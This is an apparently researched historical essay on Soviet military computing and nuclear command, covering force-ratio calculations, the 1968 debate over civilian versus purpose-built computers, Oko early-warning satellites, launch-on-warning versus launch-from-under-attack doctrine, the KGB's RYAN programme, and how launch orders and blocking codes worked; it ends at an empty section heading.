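The staff first counts each side's weapons. Because a tank and a gun are not equally useful, it then multiplies each count by the weapon's value relative to a standard tank.

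| Weapon | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 600 × 1.0 = 600 | 300 × 1.2 = 360 |
| Guns | 800 × 0.8 = 640 | 500 × 0.8 = 400 |
| Anti-tank missile launchers | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 200 × 0.5 = 100 |
| Total | 1,290 | 860 |

Dividing 1,290 by 860 gives the attacker an overall advantage of 1.5 to 1. He can raise it locally by concentrating his forces. If he sends 70 percent of his strength (903 points) down a road where the defender has 40 percent of his own (344 points), the ratio there is about 2.6 to 1. If a preliminary strike destroys a quarter of the defenders on that road, 258 points remain and the ratio rises to 3.5 to 1.

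A computer can repeat this calculation for hundreds of possible plans, but people still have to make several judgements. They have to set the weights. If an anti-tank launcher should count as 1.5 tanks rather than half a tank, the overall advantage drops from 1.5 to about 1.3. They also have to decide whether to accept the danger on the rest of the front, where the plan leaves the attacker outnumbered, with 387 points against 516.

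The hardest thing to judge is whether the defender will guess the plan, which cannot be calculated. If he does, and moves half of his remaining forces to the threatened road before the strike, he will have 602 points there and the attacker's advantage will return to 1.5 to 1. The figure of 40 percent may also be out of date, since a front's staff in those years could need four to five hours to collect a complete picture after a massed nuclear strike.

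### Which decisions can become algorithms?

An algorithm is a set of rules that solves a problem when someone follows them in order. Anureyev and Khabarov gave the example of forecasting radiation. Officers use fixed mathematical relationships to predict how contaminated the ground will be from the details of a nuclear explosion and the weather, so every competent officer should get the same answer.

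They matched other mathematical methods to other tasks. Linear programming, which finds the best use of limited resources, suited distributing warheads among targets. Queueing theory, which deals with customers waiting for service, could describe a group of anti-aircraft missile launchers, with the attacking aircraft as the customers. They thought game theory, the mathematics of choices between opponents, might help a commander decide how much of his force to hold in reserve.

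The lecturers judged whether a task could be automated by whether its important factors could be expressed as numbers. Weapons control was relatively easy to automate because speed, altitude and coordinates are numerical. They considered the work of a large headquarters very difficult to formalise because it involved so many connections between branches, departments and levels of command. Even when a problem suits linear programming, a person has to choose the aim. For example, a computer can distribute warheads to destroy the most targets or to leave the most warheads in reserve.

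The general V. V. Druzhinin and the engineer D. S. Kontorov later wrote a book on this subject, *Concept, Algorithm, Decision* (1972), which the US Air Force had translated into English. One can read the title as a sequence of steps in which a commander forms a concept, a machine works through the algorithm and the commander decides. That reading would agree with what Anureyev and Khabarov were teaching in secret four years earlier, which left the decision on a large operation to the commander.

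### Civilian computers or a purpose-built system?

By 1968 the ground forces had spent about ten years on automation without getting a working field system. Kurochkin (1976) thought he knew a faster way. His article *Speeding up the Automation of Control Processes in Ground Forces Formations*, originally published in the year's first issue of *Military Thought*, described two options. The army could develop an integrated system, with special military computers and new communications from the battalion up to the front. Or it could use general-purpose computers from the civilian economy and its existing telephone, telegraph and radio links.

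He preferred the civilian machines because they already existed and, by his rough estimate, would cost several dozen times less than the integrated system. He had also supervised a trial of OPYT (Russian for "experience" or "experiment"), a system that the Leningrad Military District began building around a URAL-4 computer in 1963. In everyday work, it cut the time per problem by a factor of 3.1 and the labour by a factor of 6.4. In exercises, the factors were 2.5 and 4.7. During one exercise, it produced more than 350 solutions for a front offensive, using about a third fewer communication channels than the planners considered necessary.

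Kurochkin admitted that ordinary lines garbled too much data. A wire link corrupted about one character in 1,000 and a radio link about one in 100, while the computer could tolerate only one in 100,000. At the wire rate, a front's million characters a day would contain 1,000 errors. He proposed that operators read messages back or send everything three times. For the battlefield, he suggested putting two of the newer MINSK-22 computers in vehicles at each front and army command post, one working and one in reserve.

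Five colonels replied later that year in separate comments under the same title, translated in Kolgushkin, Chernyshev and colleagues (1976), *Speeding Up the Automation of Control Processes in Ground Forces Formations*. All five accepted civilian computers for peacetime offices and training, but four argued that these machines would fail in war.

Kolgushkin objected that staffs would still be too slow. They needed urgent information within two to five minutes of an event, which meant handling it 20 to 30 times faster than they did. If they handled it only three times faster, the enemy could still fire first and move his launchers. Kolgushkin took the threefold figure, 3.1, from Kurochkin's peacetime results. Kurochkin reported only 2.5 for exercises, which made Kolgushkin's case stronger than he presented it.

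Chernyshev thought Kurochkin was automating the wrong work. Calculations would go faster, but officers would still collect and forward reports by hand, which caused most of the delay. In mathematical models used by Chernyshev's group, automating only the calculations shortened the whole cycle of command by 16 percent. If automation reached down to the battalion, troops could begin to act on an army commander's decision three to four times sooner than if it began at the army's own staff.

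Anureyev and Khabarov's lecture supports Chernyshev on this point. They found that the computer's calculations usually took only 5 percent of the time needed to solve a problem in an exercise. The rest was spent preparing data, sending it and copying it into records. The whole job took 60 to 90 minutes on average, so even an infinitely fast computer would have saved less than five minutes. Better preparation by experienced officers could bring the total down to 25 or 30 minutes.

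Sagaydak pointed out that peacetime problems arrived on a schedule and were largely unrelated. In battle, the machines would have to solve many connected problems at once, and the staff could not spare officers to translate reports into machine code. Malenko, who wrote about communications, considered it impossible to read back or repeat every message in the field. He explained that a person can often correct a misspelt word from the rest of the sentence, but enciphered data contains no such clues, so one wrong character can produce a wrong answer.

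Khabarov largely took Kurochkin's side. He agreed that the army would eventually need an integrated system, but saw no reason for it to go without useful machines in the meantime. An order the defence minister had issued in September 1967, before the argument appeared in print, also supported his position. It required computer centres with MINSK-22 machines, the computers Kurochkin preferred, at the headquarters of all military districts by 1970.

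The critics had the better case about combat. Kurochkin showed that a computer helped with planning before an operation and with routine supply, but his trial ran over rented peacetime lines and in exercises where nobody destroyed the transmitters. The critics, however, relied on models, and they compared a real system with one that nobody had built.

### Air and missile defence

Soviet engineers could leave interception to machines more easily than any other part of combat. Anureyev and Khabarov put the speed of aircraft and similar vehicles at 3,500 kilometres an hour and that of ballistic missiles at 25,000. If an operator takes ten seconds to read a radar screen and pass the position on, the aircraft has moved almost 10 kilometres and the missile about 70.

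Guiding an interceptor to a target is also a narrow problem. A radar repeatedly measures the target's position, and a computer uses the measurements to predict its path. The computer then calculates where the interceptor can meet the target and sends corrections as new measurements arrive. This is feedback in the strict sense, and a programmer can express the goal as a distance between two objects. Deciding whether an unidentified aircraft is hostile is a different kind of problem, which a precise track does not settle.

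Anureyev and Khabarov told their students in 1968 that "fully automated" control was already working inside individual anti-aircraft missile systems, and that whole air defence units had automated command systems. They named no equipment and gave no test results. *A vezetés automatizálásának alapelvei és első eredményei a szovjet fegyveres erőknél II* (Négyesi, 2016), a Hungarian study of early Soviet military computing, identifies some of the machines. The M-4, built in 1958 and 1959, processed radar data as it came in and remained at radar stations until 1966. The computer designer Sergei Lebedev's team developed the M-40 in 1956. It carried out 40,000 operations a second and helped radars detect and track ballistic missiles.

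Kitov's centre designed a faster machine, the M-100, for air defence. Isaev, who led the work on its memory, puts its speed at 100,000 operations a second. A defence ministry commission recommended it for mass production, but the ministry was closing the workshops at its research institutes around the time of Kitov's disgrace. The experimental machine went to a military school in Kiev, which used it to train future officers.

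### Computers in the field

Outside air defence, computers reached mobile headquarters slowly. In 1970 Zakharov described three stages of automation. Headquarters would first install separate computers, then automate whole areas of their work, and finally connect many levels of command in one integrated system. He thought the General Staff was just finishing the first stage. Engineers had tested the basic parts of the integrated system on a special computer, and he hoped that large staffs would introduce it "in the coming years".

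The production figures Négyesi collected suggest a much longer wait. Factories made 953 MINSK-22 computers for civilian and military customers between 1965 and 1970. Between 1972 and 1975 they made 12 Beta-2s, mobile command complexes that combined computers with radios and other equipment for commanders. An improved version, the Beta-3M, followed around 1980, and factories made 50 of them over the next decade. The integrated field system that Kurochkin's critics had wanted eventually took the form of Manevr ("manoeuvre"), a network of command vehicles for mobile headquarters. It entered service only in the 1980s, well over ten years after the colonels had argued that the army could not fight a modern war without such a system.

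### What held the programme back?

Poor hardware was part of the problem. In *Soviet Computers and Cybernetics* (1980), Captain Mark Gilbert of the US Army surveyed complaints in the Soviet press. The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov complained in 1966 that processors ran reliably but the devices attached to them broke down "practically every day". Many organisations used their computers at less than half capacity. These complaints mostly concern civilian industry, and Gilbert warns that military technology was generally better. *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman 1989) cites 1985 estimates that the Soviet Union was 10 to 15 years behind the West in computing, but Wellman thinks its military and space programmes had some success with computers.

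Négyesi disagrees, concluding that Soviet automation did not lag behind the West at all. His evidence is a list of machines and production runs, much of it from the same Russian museum that published Isaev's memoir. It establishes that Soviet engineers could design capable computers, but not how well those computers worked together, which Soviet officers complained about most.

Many of the machines could not exchange data. Négyesi writes that by the 1970s industry had produced about 300 types of special mobile equipment for the army, because secrecy and barriers between ministries led several organisations to develop different machines for the same task. Sagaydak blamed the lack of a single body in charge of automating the ground forces. He thought the money spent without coordination over ten years could have paid for a substantial part of an integrated system. Two years later, Zakharov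 still complained that the variety of computers made direct data exchange difficult. He hoped a new generation of compatible machines would solve the problem.

Getting data into the computers was just as hard. Planning an operation in one theatre involved several thousand items, each with eight to ten characteristics, and mobilisation planning involved tens of millions of entries. Staffs entered most of this by hand. Programs also took so long to write that some were out of date before anyone used them. Zakharov partly blamed headquarters that took little interest in a program until it was finished and then had to have it rewritten.

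Officers did resist computers, though there is less evidence of this than of the technical failures. Gilbert found a 1968 article that accused people in many fields of refusing to accept the importance of computers. Zakharov warned against fitting the new machines to old ways of working, which suggests that staffs were doing so. Kurochkin recalled that in the early exercises, combined-arms staffs were very cautious about the computer's answers and usually repeated the calculations by hand. This checking cancelled the time saved, but it was a sensible way to test an unfamiliar machine. Kurochkin said it helped persuade commanders, who began to trust the computers once the two sets of answers agreed.

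## How did machines judge whether an attack had begun?

Computers had to turn signals from satellites and radars into a report that a nuclear missile attack had begun, with an estimate of its size and targets. People then had minutes to decide whether to believe the report. Officers watching for missiles could not recheck the calculations by hand, as staff officers could when they distrusted a computer's plan for a land battle.

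### From the sensor to the leader

An infrared sensor in space can detect a missile's hot exhaust during the first few minutes of flight, while its motor burns. Radars in the country under attack can detect the warheads much later, when they come within range.

The Oko satellites watched for the exhaust of launching missiles. According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), their sensors could distinguish a burning motor from black space but not from the Earth's surface, so each satellite had to look past the edge of the planet at a shallow angle. Each followed an elongated orbit that rose to about 39,700 kilometres and took just under 12 hours. A satellite could watch the American missile fields for about six hours a day, so continuous cover needed at least four. The designers planned for nine, which would let several watch the same fields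 at once and make it less likely that sunlight or its reflection off clouds would blind them all.

The radars came first. Podvig identifies the pair that entered service in 1970 as Dnestr-Ms, an older type than the Dneprs that Ryabikhin names. Podvig thinks their main purpose was to alert the missile defences around Moscow. Designers did not propose a single system of radars and satellites that could support launch on warning until about 1972. By January 1979 the radars also covered the North Atlantic, the eastern Mediterranean and parts of the Pacific and Indian oceans. They measured a warhead's path more accurately than a satellite could, which helped in estimating the scale of an attack.

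A satellite alarm had to pass through four command posts. It began at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control station south-west of Moscow, where a computer processed the data and operators could also look at a picture from the sensors. It then went to the early-warning army's command post, the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces and finally the General Staff's central command post, which had the authority to act.

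The computer graded the alarm on a scale from a single target to a massive launch. The grade mattered because the Soviet Union had built the system to detect an attack large enough to threaten the country's ability to retaliate. Podvig writes that nobody required the system to catch every isolated launch, and it never could. Soviet leaders might not have responded to a lone missile. Khromov, one of Podvig's main witnesses, told him that they might not have retaliated even after a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have treated it as an accident.

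Officers at the higher posts probably had to confirm a satellite alarm before it was passed up the chain. But according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the signal might travel to the top automatically, without anyone's confirmation, if the number of signs of an attack passed a certain minimum, which the chapter does not give. Podvig still treats this as a possibility in 2025, likely in the case of "a massive launch", and adds that the lower posts would send their own assessments afterwards.

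Such a rule automates the transmission of an alarm but not the decision. It stops a junior officer from holding up the alarm while he decides whether it is real. He can still report that he thinks it is false, but his superiors will already have seen it. This saves time in a real attack but puts more false alarms in front of senior people.

Senior officials read the warning on Krokus terminals, which displayed the scale of the possible attack and the area where the warheads would probably land. The highest military officers used this information to judge whether the signal was credible. Duty officers at the command posts also checked the signal against whatever other information they had, including the satellite pictures.

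A full "missile attack" signal normally required the radars to confirm what the satellites had detected. The radars could also produce the signal alone, since the satellites did not cover every place from which a missile might come. In that case the system probably applied stricter criteria and tracked the targets for longer, so an attack that the satellites missed would take longer to confirm, in addition to being noticed later.

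### A time budget

The General Staff Academy's 1968 lecture provides figures for a timeline of attack and response. They imply that a Minuteman missile launched from the United States would take about 33 minutes to arrive, and that Soviet radars would detect it 17 minutes before impact. The lecturers allowed three minutes to launch a modern Soviet missile. No source gives times for the human steps, so these are assumptions: two minutes for checking, three for connecting the leaders and two for transmitting the order.

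| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | American missiles leave their silos, and satellites detect them almost at once |
| 16 | Radars detect the warheads |
| 18 | Command posts finish checking the two sets of data |
| 21 | The leaders are all on the line |
| 28 | Last moment to decide |
| 30 | The order reaches the missile crews |
| 33 | Soviet missiles take off as the first warheads land |

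The leaders have seven minutes, from minute 21 to minute 28, to decide whether to start a nuclear war. If the General Staff calls them as soon as the satellite alarm arrives, they are on the line by minute 18 and have ten minutes to decide.

Better equipment did little to improve these figures. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, calculated warning times for attacks on Moscow with the forces and radars of the time. Two independent kinds of sensor might confirm an attack only 15 to 17 minutes before impact, almost exactly as the lecturers' radar figures imply, and in some cases only 10 minutes before. With the same time allowed for the human steps, a 10-minute warning leaves no time to decide. Podvig estimated that the United States could in most cases confirm a Russian attack 20 to 25 minutes before impact, which would leave its leaders 10 to 15 minutes to decide.

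Geography explains most of the difference. Russia lacked forward radars, and American submarines could fire from nearby waters, with missiles arriving in 15 minutes or less. Russian submarines stayed further from the American coast, so their missiles needed about 25 minutes.

### Why satellites did not help more

A satellite can detect a launch from the United States about 15 minutes before radars can, but a leader who insists on confirmation from both still has to wait for the radars. In the time budget above, the satellite warning saves him only the three minutes needed to connect the call.

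The Soviet Union tried to obtain a second source of early warning. Its 1972 plan included over-the-horizon radars, which bounced signals off the upper atmosphere to detect launches on American territory while the missiles' motors were still burning. If the radars had worked, leaders could have had two independent sources within minutes. Podvig writes that they failed to meet expectations and played no significant role.

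Oko also could not detect submarine-launched missiles, which could arrive soonest. Its designers left them out deliberately because they did not think these missiles alone seriously threatened Soviet strategic forces. That was reasonable because the missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos, but they could still reach leaders in Moscow before any others. The first of a second generation of satellites, meant to cover the oceans, reached orbit only in February 1991.

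The early satellites were unreliable. Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 were destroyed this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983.

### The "small civil war"

Soviet leaders could not count on having time to decide, so the country needed forces that did not depend on having that time. It chose such forces during a dispute over which missiles to buy. In the late 1960s, rival design bureaus were promoting different missiles and different ideas of how the country should use them. The dispute became known as the "small civil war", and the government appointed a high-level commission to settle it.

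Until then, planners had little strategy. Podvig thinks they largely left the matter to circumstances, and that some scenarios of the 1960s allowed for striking first. When the commission examined the question, it recommended riding out an attack before retaliating, which Podvig also calls a "deep second strike".

The choice meant that engineers had to harden the silos and build a command system that would still work after a nuclear attack. It also favoured missiles with several warheads, each aimed at its own target. Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021), a post on Podvig's website, gives the example of about 200 heavy missiles of which only a handful survive. Five surviving missiles could reply with five warheads if each carried one, or 50 if each carried ten.

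Soviet planners considered launch on warning at the same time and rejected it. Podvig gives two main reasons besides the shortage of time for leaders to confirm an attack and respond. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet force in its silos, so the Soviet Union could wait and still have missiles left to retaliate. Waiting for explosions also meant that leaders did not have to rely on early-warning computers to judge whether an attack had begun.

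Washington saw the same missiles differently, because a heavy missile with ten warheads would be as useful for destroying American silos in a surprise attack as for retaliation. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) quotes an American estimate that the Soviet Union could threaten the land-based missile force by firing as few as 210 of its 1,400 missiles. Podvig's own estimates of the threat are much lower. He writes that the Soviet missiles could have destroyed no more than about 20 percent of the Minuteman silos in the 1970s, and might have destroyed more than half only in the 1980s. The second figure is hardly reassuring, so his case that Moscow never planned such a strike rests more on the history of the commission than on the missiles' capabilities.

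The estimate that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack comes from the undated note on mobile missiles in Kataev's papers. The note lists 24 launchers on railway trains, with 240 warheads, and 243 on road vehicles, with one warhead each. (It gives the total as 257 launchers, but these figures add up to 267.) Only 20 percent of the regiments were on patrol routes or at field positions at any time. The planners therefore seem to have assumed that an attack would destroy nearly all the launchers at their bases and some of those in the field. Fifteen percent of the 483 warheads is about 72, close to the 80 targets that, according to the note, the survivors would hit.

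### Waiting for the first explosions

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began to add a faster option, launch from under attack. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *A note on mobile missiles* (2021), missiles in silos would cover about 70 percent of the Rocket Forces' targets in such a launch. If Soviet forces waited out the attack before retaliating, many of those silos would already be destroyed.

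The best explanation of how these options differed comes from Khromov, who had worked since the 1960s with the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons programmes. He handwrote his comments in a copy of the Russian edition of Podvig's book, and Podvig translated two of them in a 2019 post on the Russian Nuclear Forces Project site. In Russian, a *vstrechnyy* strike is launched before the enemy's warheads land and an *otvetnyy* strike is launched after.

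| Russian term | English equivalent | When the leaders can give the launch order |
|---|---|---|
| Vstrechnyy udar | Launch on warning | Before any warhead has landed |
| Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar | Launch from under attack | After the first explosions, with the attack still going on |
| Otvetnyy udar | Retaliation after ride-out | After the attack |

The middle term, otvetno-vstrechnyy, is confusing because it combines the other two. Podvig says that writers often mistakenly use it to mean launch on warning. Khromov states that in an otvetno-vstrechnyy strike some incoming warheads have already reached their targets, and that this is "exactly the sign" by which the leadership establishes that the attack is real.

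Early warning still has a purpose under this plan. Khromov wrote that the minutes between the first alarm and the first explosion are for deciding how to respond and preparing the strike. In the time budget above, the leaders no longer have to commit by minute 28. They can send the preliminary command and wait until minute 33 to see whether anything explodes, which it won't if the computer was wrong.

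To give the leaders more time, the engineers had to build stronger missiles. A missile fired in the middle of an attack must be able to take off after a warhead has hit the next silo, and then fly through the debris. The designers of the R-36M2, a heavy missile, hardened everything from its electronics to its body, and its black coating apparently helped it survive flying through a mushroom cloud. Khromov told Podvig that this programme cost as much as building the hardened silos had in the early 1970s.

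He also explained that ride-out remained the primary option because it demanded less of the missiles and the command system and gave leaders longer to decide. Keeping both options also meant that an attacker could not be sure which one he would face.

### Why Podvig's accounts differ

Khromov's account conflicts with the 2001 chapter, which treats launch on warning as a main option in Soviet doctrine. Podvig edited the book containing it, but he is now the leading source for the opposite view.

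Podvig's view changed gradually. In *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (1994), he called the warning satellites vital to a launch-on-warning capability. By 2002 he thought early warning had only a limited role in Soviet nuclear operations. In 2006 he argued that Russia could not rely on launch on warning in peacetime but seemed to have the option in a crisis, and that this was "most certainly" the warning system's primary mission. In the posts of 2019 and 2021 and the paper of 2025, he went further and ruled out launch on warning as part of Soviet planning.

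Podvig explains part of the change, writing that American debates had heavily influenced the book's terminology and that Khromov's comments corrected it. The later account is probably better, because it draws on a witness who worked on the programmes and is consistent with the note on mobile missiles, which mentions ride-out and launch from under attack but not launch on warning. The support is still thin. Khromov worked in industry, not in the General Staff, his comments are known through Podvig, and a short note need not list every option. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system was technically capable of launch on warning. His account concerns what the leaders planned to do, which is harder to establish than what the equipment allowed.

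The two accounts imply different levels of danger from the warning computers. If the 2001 chapter is right, a convincing false alarm could have led to a nuclear launch within minutes, with only the leaders' doubts to prevent it. If Podvig's later work is right, the same alarm would have led at most to the preliminary command, and the absence of explosions would then have exposed the error. The false alarms of 1983 and 1995 seem much less dangerous on this later account. Many Western descriptions of Soviet missiles as ready to fire at the first signal depend on the 2001 account.

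### What Russian doctrine says now

Russia has since put launch on warning into its published policy. In its June 2020 doctrine, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on receipt of "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking it or its allies. The November 2024 version adds "reliable data on the massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means". The new wording extends beyond ballistic missiles to aircraft but applies only to a massive attack, a condition absent from the 2020 clause on ballistic missiles. Podvig agrees that both texts clearly allow a launch based on early-warning data alone.

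He doubts that these public statements describe what Russia would do. They may be meant to make an attacker less confident, and permitting launch on warning does not make it the preferred option. The geography that made launch on warning impractical for the Soviet Union has not changed, so he expects the basic procedures have not changed much either.

Kaushal and Dolzikova (2025), in *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, take the change more seriously and see 2020 as a break in Russia's declared policy. They trace it to a fear, much sharper since 2017, that the United States could destroy Russian nuclear forces with a combination of nuclear and conventional weapons. They write that states that fear a disarming strike tend to adopt launch on warning. They infer Russian thinking mostly from journals, speeches and policy documents, which are good evidence of Russia's fears but weaker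 evidence of its procedures.

The two views are compatible, since Moscow may want the option out of growing fear and still be unable to depend on it because the warning time is so short. Theodore Postol, an American physicist quoted in Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022), thinks that with so little time, Russian leaders who want to be certain of retaliating will have to give launch authority to people in the field in advance, at the risk of an enormous launch by mistake.

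According to headlines in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Blog archive*, the warning system seemed to be down to three satellites in March 2025, and its satellites were "not in good shape" that December but "may not be dead yet" as of January 2026. Podvig argued in 2006 that repairing the system could add to the danger, because operators who know their equipment is poor are slow to believe its warnings, and an upgrade might raise their confidence by more than it improved the equipment.

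### RYAN

Satellites and radars could detect missiles only after launch. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, set out to detect the decision to launch them. Its chairman, Yuri Andropov, ordered officers abroad to look for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

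Much of what is known about it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence and later published some of Moscow's instructions. Officers had to count the lighted windows in government buildings at night, watch the movements of senior officials and look for blood drives. Moscow also wanted to know if the price paid to British blood donors rose, apparently unaware that donors were unpaid.

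The KGB also had a computer model, a correlation-of-forces calculation for whole countries. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a White House advisory panel, described it in a secret 1990 review of the war scare, which the American government released in 2015. The model combined some 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data into a score for Soviet power, with the United States fixed at 100. A score of 60 counted as safe and anything below 40 as dangerously weak. In 1984 the Soviet score reportedly stood at 45. Because the model treated Soviet weakness as a sign of danger, a bad year for the Soviet economy could make an American attack look more likely even if nothing had changed in Washington.

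The reports from abroad had a different flaw, which was that several warning signs could share one innocent cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the windows of a defence ministry are lit late on 50 percent of nights before an attack and on 40 percent of ordinary nights. Seeing them lit should then raise the odds of an attack by a factor of only 1.25. Ten independent signs of that strength would raise the odds about ninefold. But if all ten have the same innocent cause, such as a budget deadline or a military exercise, together they provide little more evidence than one, and an analyst who counts them separately will greatly overestimate the odds of an attack.

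Gordievsky described how the demand for reports made this worse. Officers in London did not believe that an attack was coming, but they had little to gain by saying so and reported, without comment, the signs they had been told to look for. Moscow took the reports as confirmation of its fears and asked for more. Akhromeev dismissed the stories of a war scare as a defector's inventions, but East German intelligence files also record the programme, so the dispute is about how far the leadership believed the results.

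## How did a launch order travel, and what stopped an officer from launching alone?

After Soviet leaders decided to respond to a warning, their order had to reach missile bases thousands of kilometres away. The designers had to make sure that a real order would get through and that nobody could launch without one. In the early years, the armed forces used sealed packets to pass on orders and stored warheads separately from the missiles to prevent unauthorised launches.

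### Warheads kept apart

Until 1958 the Soviet weapons industry stored nuclear weapons, assembled them and delivered them to the troops. That year a new part of the defence ministry, the 12th Main Directorate (12th GUMO), took over this work, which it still does. Its units would have fitted the stored warheads to the early missiles and loaded the bombers. Podvig has found no sign that Soviet bombers ever carried nuclear weapons on patrol.

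A rebellious missile commander therefore could not launch a nuclear strike without the GUMO officer who held the warheads, and that officer had no missile to deliver them.

The codes sent with a launch order only let an officer check that it was genuine. They could not stop him from knowingly launching without one, because the weapons themselves had no locks.

### The packets of October 1962

Valery Yarynich, the retired rocket-forces colonel, had served in the first Soviet division of intercontinental missiles, based north of Kirov, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). During the Cuban missile crisis, he represented the rocket forces' staff at the 42nd Missile Division at Nizhny Tagil, in the Urals. He recalled in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) that he had to make sure the division received its orders from Moscow and, if necessary, launched its missiles on time. By his count,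 the Soviet Union then had only 25 intercontinental missiles in two divisions, so one lost message could have stopped a large part of the force from launching.

According to Goldmanis's *The Soviet Nuclear Defense System* (2015), which draws partly on Hoffman's book, Moscow sent a codeword by radio or cable over a system called Monolith. The duty officer then took a sealed packet from a safe, opened it and followed the instructions inside. In one drill, an officer's hands shook so badly that he could not open the packet in time. Goldmanis writes that the rocket forces then replaced the scissors used to open the packets with a zip.

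At Nizhny Tagil, Yarynich took a message from the teleprinter operator and read BRONTOZAVR ("brontosaurus"), a codeword the division had never received before. It was an order to move from standby to full combat alert. The packet contained new wartime radio call signs and frequencies, which the staff had to forward to other bases. Yarynich thought it unreasonable to change them then, because a unit that missed the change could be listening on the wrong frequency when the next order came. Moscow also could not cancel a Monolith order once it had gone out.

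BRONTOZAVR raised the alert but did not launch anything, and the missiles at Nizhny Tagil had not yet been fuelled, so the story is poor evidence that the Soviet Union came close to firing. It is more useful for showing how the procedure worked, although it rests on one man's memory. According to West Hawaii Today, Yarynich came to believe that the "brains" of nuclear forces were more vulnerable and more important than the rockets and warheads.

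### From packets to Signal

Silos made the packets and the practice of keeping warheads apart from rockets inadequate. With the warhead already fitted, a crew could launch within minutes of receiving an order, so using codewords and packets could easily take longer than the launch. The same crew also controlled both the rocket and the warhead.

Signal, an automated system that Goldmanis dates to 1967, replaced the packets. Headquarters could use it to send about 30 prepared orders, such as an order to raise combat readiness. Signal automated only the transmission, so officers at the other end still had to carry out the order. In the 1970s, Signal-M connected the highest command to the lowest, when officers could already launch the new RS-20 heavy missiles by remote control. Signal-A followed in 1985. Its computers could send new flight plans to the silos in 52 seconds, so commanders could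 retarget missiles remotely. Monolith codewords remained in use alongside these systems.

These figures are uncertain. Goldmanis writes about shortwave radio stations and makes mistakes elsewhere. For example, he says that Yuri Andropov, the "new" Soviet leader, promoted Yarynich in 1984, although Andropov had taken power in 1982 and died in February 1984. The order in which the systems appeared is probably more reliable than the number of commands or seconds.

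Each new version of the command system gave officers between Moscow and the silo less to do. An officer who passes on an order can delay or garble it, but he can also question it, as some did when a fault in Signal-M sent out a false order.

### Codes that open locks

Once warheads were kept on the missiles, designers needed another way to stop a crew from firing them. They eventually added blocking devices, called permissive action links in the United States, which keep a weapon from working until it receives the right code. Podvig says only that the Soviet devices came "much later" than the first missiles.

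In the early years an officer checked the codes, but equipment checks the code for a blocking device, so a crew without that code cannot choose to go ahead anyway. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a launch order includes a unique code that proves the order is genuine, a code for the chosen mode of operations and the release codes.

Such a lock protects against anyone who does not have the code. Blair reported that the General Staff held the unlock codes, which suggests that the locks could stop a missile crew or a divisional commander but not, by themselves, the General Staff.

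### From the conference call to the silo

Writers often confuse the names of the equipment at the top of the system. *Cheget* is the "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal that accompanies the political leader. *Kavkaz* is the secure network that connects the leaders while they decide. *Kazbek* is the wider system, which includes everyone involved in commanding the strategic forces. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) quotes these definitions from Yarynich. The 2001 chapter also uses *Kazbek* for the leaders' terminals.

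If a surprise attack seems to have begun, the duty officer at the General Staff's central command post contacts the leaders over Kavkaz. If they agree on what to do, they use their Chegets to send the preliminary command.

Until the preliminary command is given, a launch order from the top would have no effect, just as a light switch does nothing while the power is off at the mains. The preliminary command also tells duty crews to take steps that will ensure a later launch order works.

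| Step | Who acts | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher readiness | The political leader, or the General Staff for some measures | Forces disperse and prepare |
| Preliminary command | The national command authority | A launch order can now get through |
| Launch order | The leaders give the order, and the General Staff sends it with the codes | Missiles can fire |

Podvig thinks leaders would not be extremely reluctant to send the preliminary command, because it does not launch any missiles. But it also removes a physical barrier to unauthorised launch in the middle of a crisis, so safety then depends much more on the codes and the people who hold them.

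If the leaders later decide to retaliate, their order goes to the central command post, which sends the launch order and codes down the chain of command and through many backup channels at once. Relay stations pass them on to submarines and bombers.

This sequence is for an attack without warning, which planners considered unlikely. They expected a serious crisis first, and perhaps a conventional war. According to the 2001 chapter, the political leader would then go to a command centre and formally take charge as supreme commander. Mobile missiles would leave their bases, submarines would put to sea, and ground crews would load nuclear weapons onto bombers. The leader could also send the preliminary command before any alarm. The briefcase matters most when the leader has had no time to reach a command centre.

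Preparing early is risky because the other side may see the preparations as a sign that an attack is coming. According to the chapter, the supreme commander would therefore probably make the decision after careful analysis. The General Staff could order some of the preparations, but it could not send the preliminary command without the national command authority.

### As unlikely as an asteroid

Khromov recalled that the designers wanted all these safeguards to make an unauthorised launch no more likely than a catastrophic asteroid collision. Podvig gives no figure for that likelihood, but asteroids about a kilometre across, which could do worldwide damage, strike roughly once every 500,000 years.

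A calculation with invented numbers shows how demanding that is. Suppose a country has 1,000 launch crews of two officers each, and both officers must act to fire. Each officer has a 1 in 10,000 chance in any given year of being willing to launch without orders. If the officers' intentions are independent, the chance that both members of a crew are willing is 1 in 100 million. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 crews has two willing officers is about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is still five times too high.

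The officers' decisions are also unlikely to be independent, because they live under the same pressures and one may persuade the other. If an officer whose partner is willing has a 1 in 100 chance of being willing too, the risk across the force rises to about 1 in 1,000 a year.

Requiring two people to act would therefore not have met the target by itself, even with officers this reliable. Disconnected links and codes held elsewhere help because they stop even a crew that wants to launch. Khromov's comparison is good evidence that the designers took the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how small they made the risk. Nobody could check whether the finished system met the target, because a few decades without an unauthorised launch are very little evidence about an event expected once in 500,000 years.

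### The "missile attack" signal

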